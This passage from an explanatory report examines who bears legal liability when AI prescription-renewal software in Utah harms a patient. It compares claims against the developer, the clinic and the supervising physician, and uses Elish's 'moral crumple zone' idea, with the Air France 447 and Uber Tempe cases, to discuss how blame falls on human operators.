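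Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, and the agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. The insurance makes it more likely that money will be available if she wins, but an insurer generally pays only what the company legally owes. The 200-dollar limit would also protect the insurer if a court upheld it. American courts often refuse to enforce such clauses in medical cases, so she might still recover the full amount. But the terms could persuade her, or a lawyer deciding whether to take the case, that suing is pointless.

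The woman could also sue the physician. She would have to show that a competent physician would have requested a blood test, and that requesting it two days after the renewal would have prevented the collapse. The second point might be hard to prove if she had taken the first tablet the day before the review. She might also seek compensation from the pharmacy or the state, but the pharmacy filled a prescription that appeared valid, and governments often have legal protection against such claims.

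A complaint to the licensing authorities might not succeed either. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. This agreement concerns professional discipline and does not by itself prevent a claim for damages.

The claim would be different if the woman lived in the EU and a clinic there had bought similar software from a developer after the new directive took effect.

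| Whom she sues | What she usually has to prove | A likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The software was defective and caused her injury | Whether safe software would have required a recent blood test |
| The clinic that used it | The clinic was at fault | Whether the clinic ignored instructions or failed to connect its records |
| The supervising physician | The physician fell below professional standards | Whether the physician had the information and time to notice the problem |

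The directive prohibits the developer from using its terms to limit what it owed her. The developer also could not reduce her compensation by pointing to the physician's mistake, although it might later recover part of the money from the physician or the clinic. She would not have to work out how to divide the blame before receiving compensation. She would still have to show that the software was defective, with the help of any presumptions that apply. If the developer had clearly required clinics to check potassium first and this clinic had not, she might have a stronger claim against the clinic.

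### The moral crumple zone

The physician in this example risks taking the blame for a system that other people designed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

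One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion focused on those errors. She argues that this drew attention away from the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice and then suddenly required them to take over.

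Operators can still be at fault. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators found that the company had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention to automated systems. The driver made a mistake, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, and it had far more power than she did to change how the work was set up.

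In Utah, the risk to physicians would change with each phase. In the first, a physician approves every renewal and is an obvious person to blame, even if the missing blood test was never available. In the third, physicians check only a small sample, so probably none of them will have seen the renewal that caused harm. Blaming the supervising physician would then make sense only if the checks had revealed a pattern that the physician ignored. Jaiswal and colleagues worry instead that responsibility will be spread so widely that nobody clearly has to answer to the patient.

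Both problems are easier to avoid if the contract assigns responsibility before anyone is hurt. A company could agree to compensate patients directly and to cover its reviewing physicians' legal costs unless they were careless. It could also record what each physician saw and how long the review took. If the record shows that a physician had eight seconds and no access to blood tests, the company will find it hard to argue that the physician was in control.
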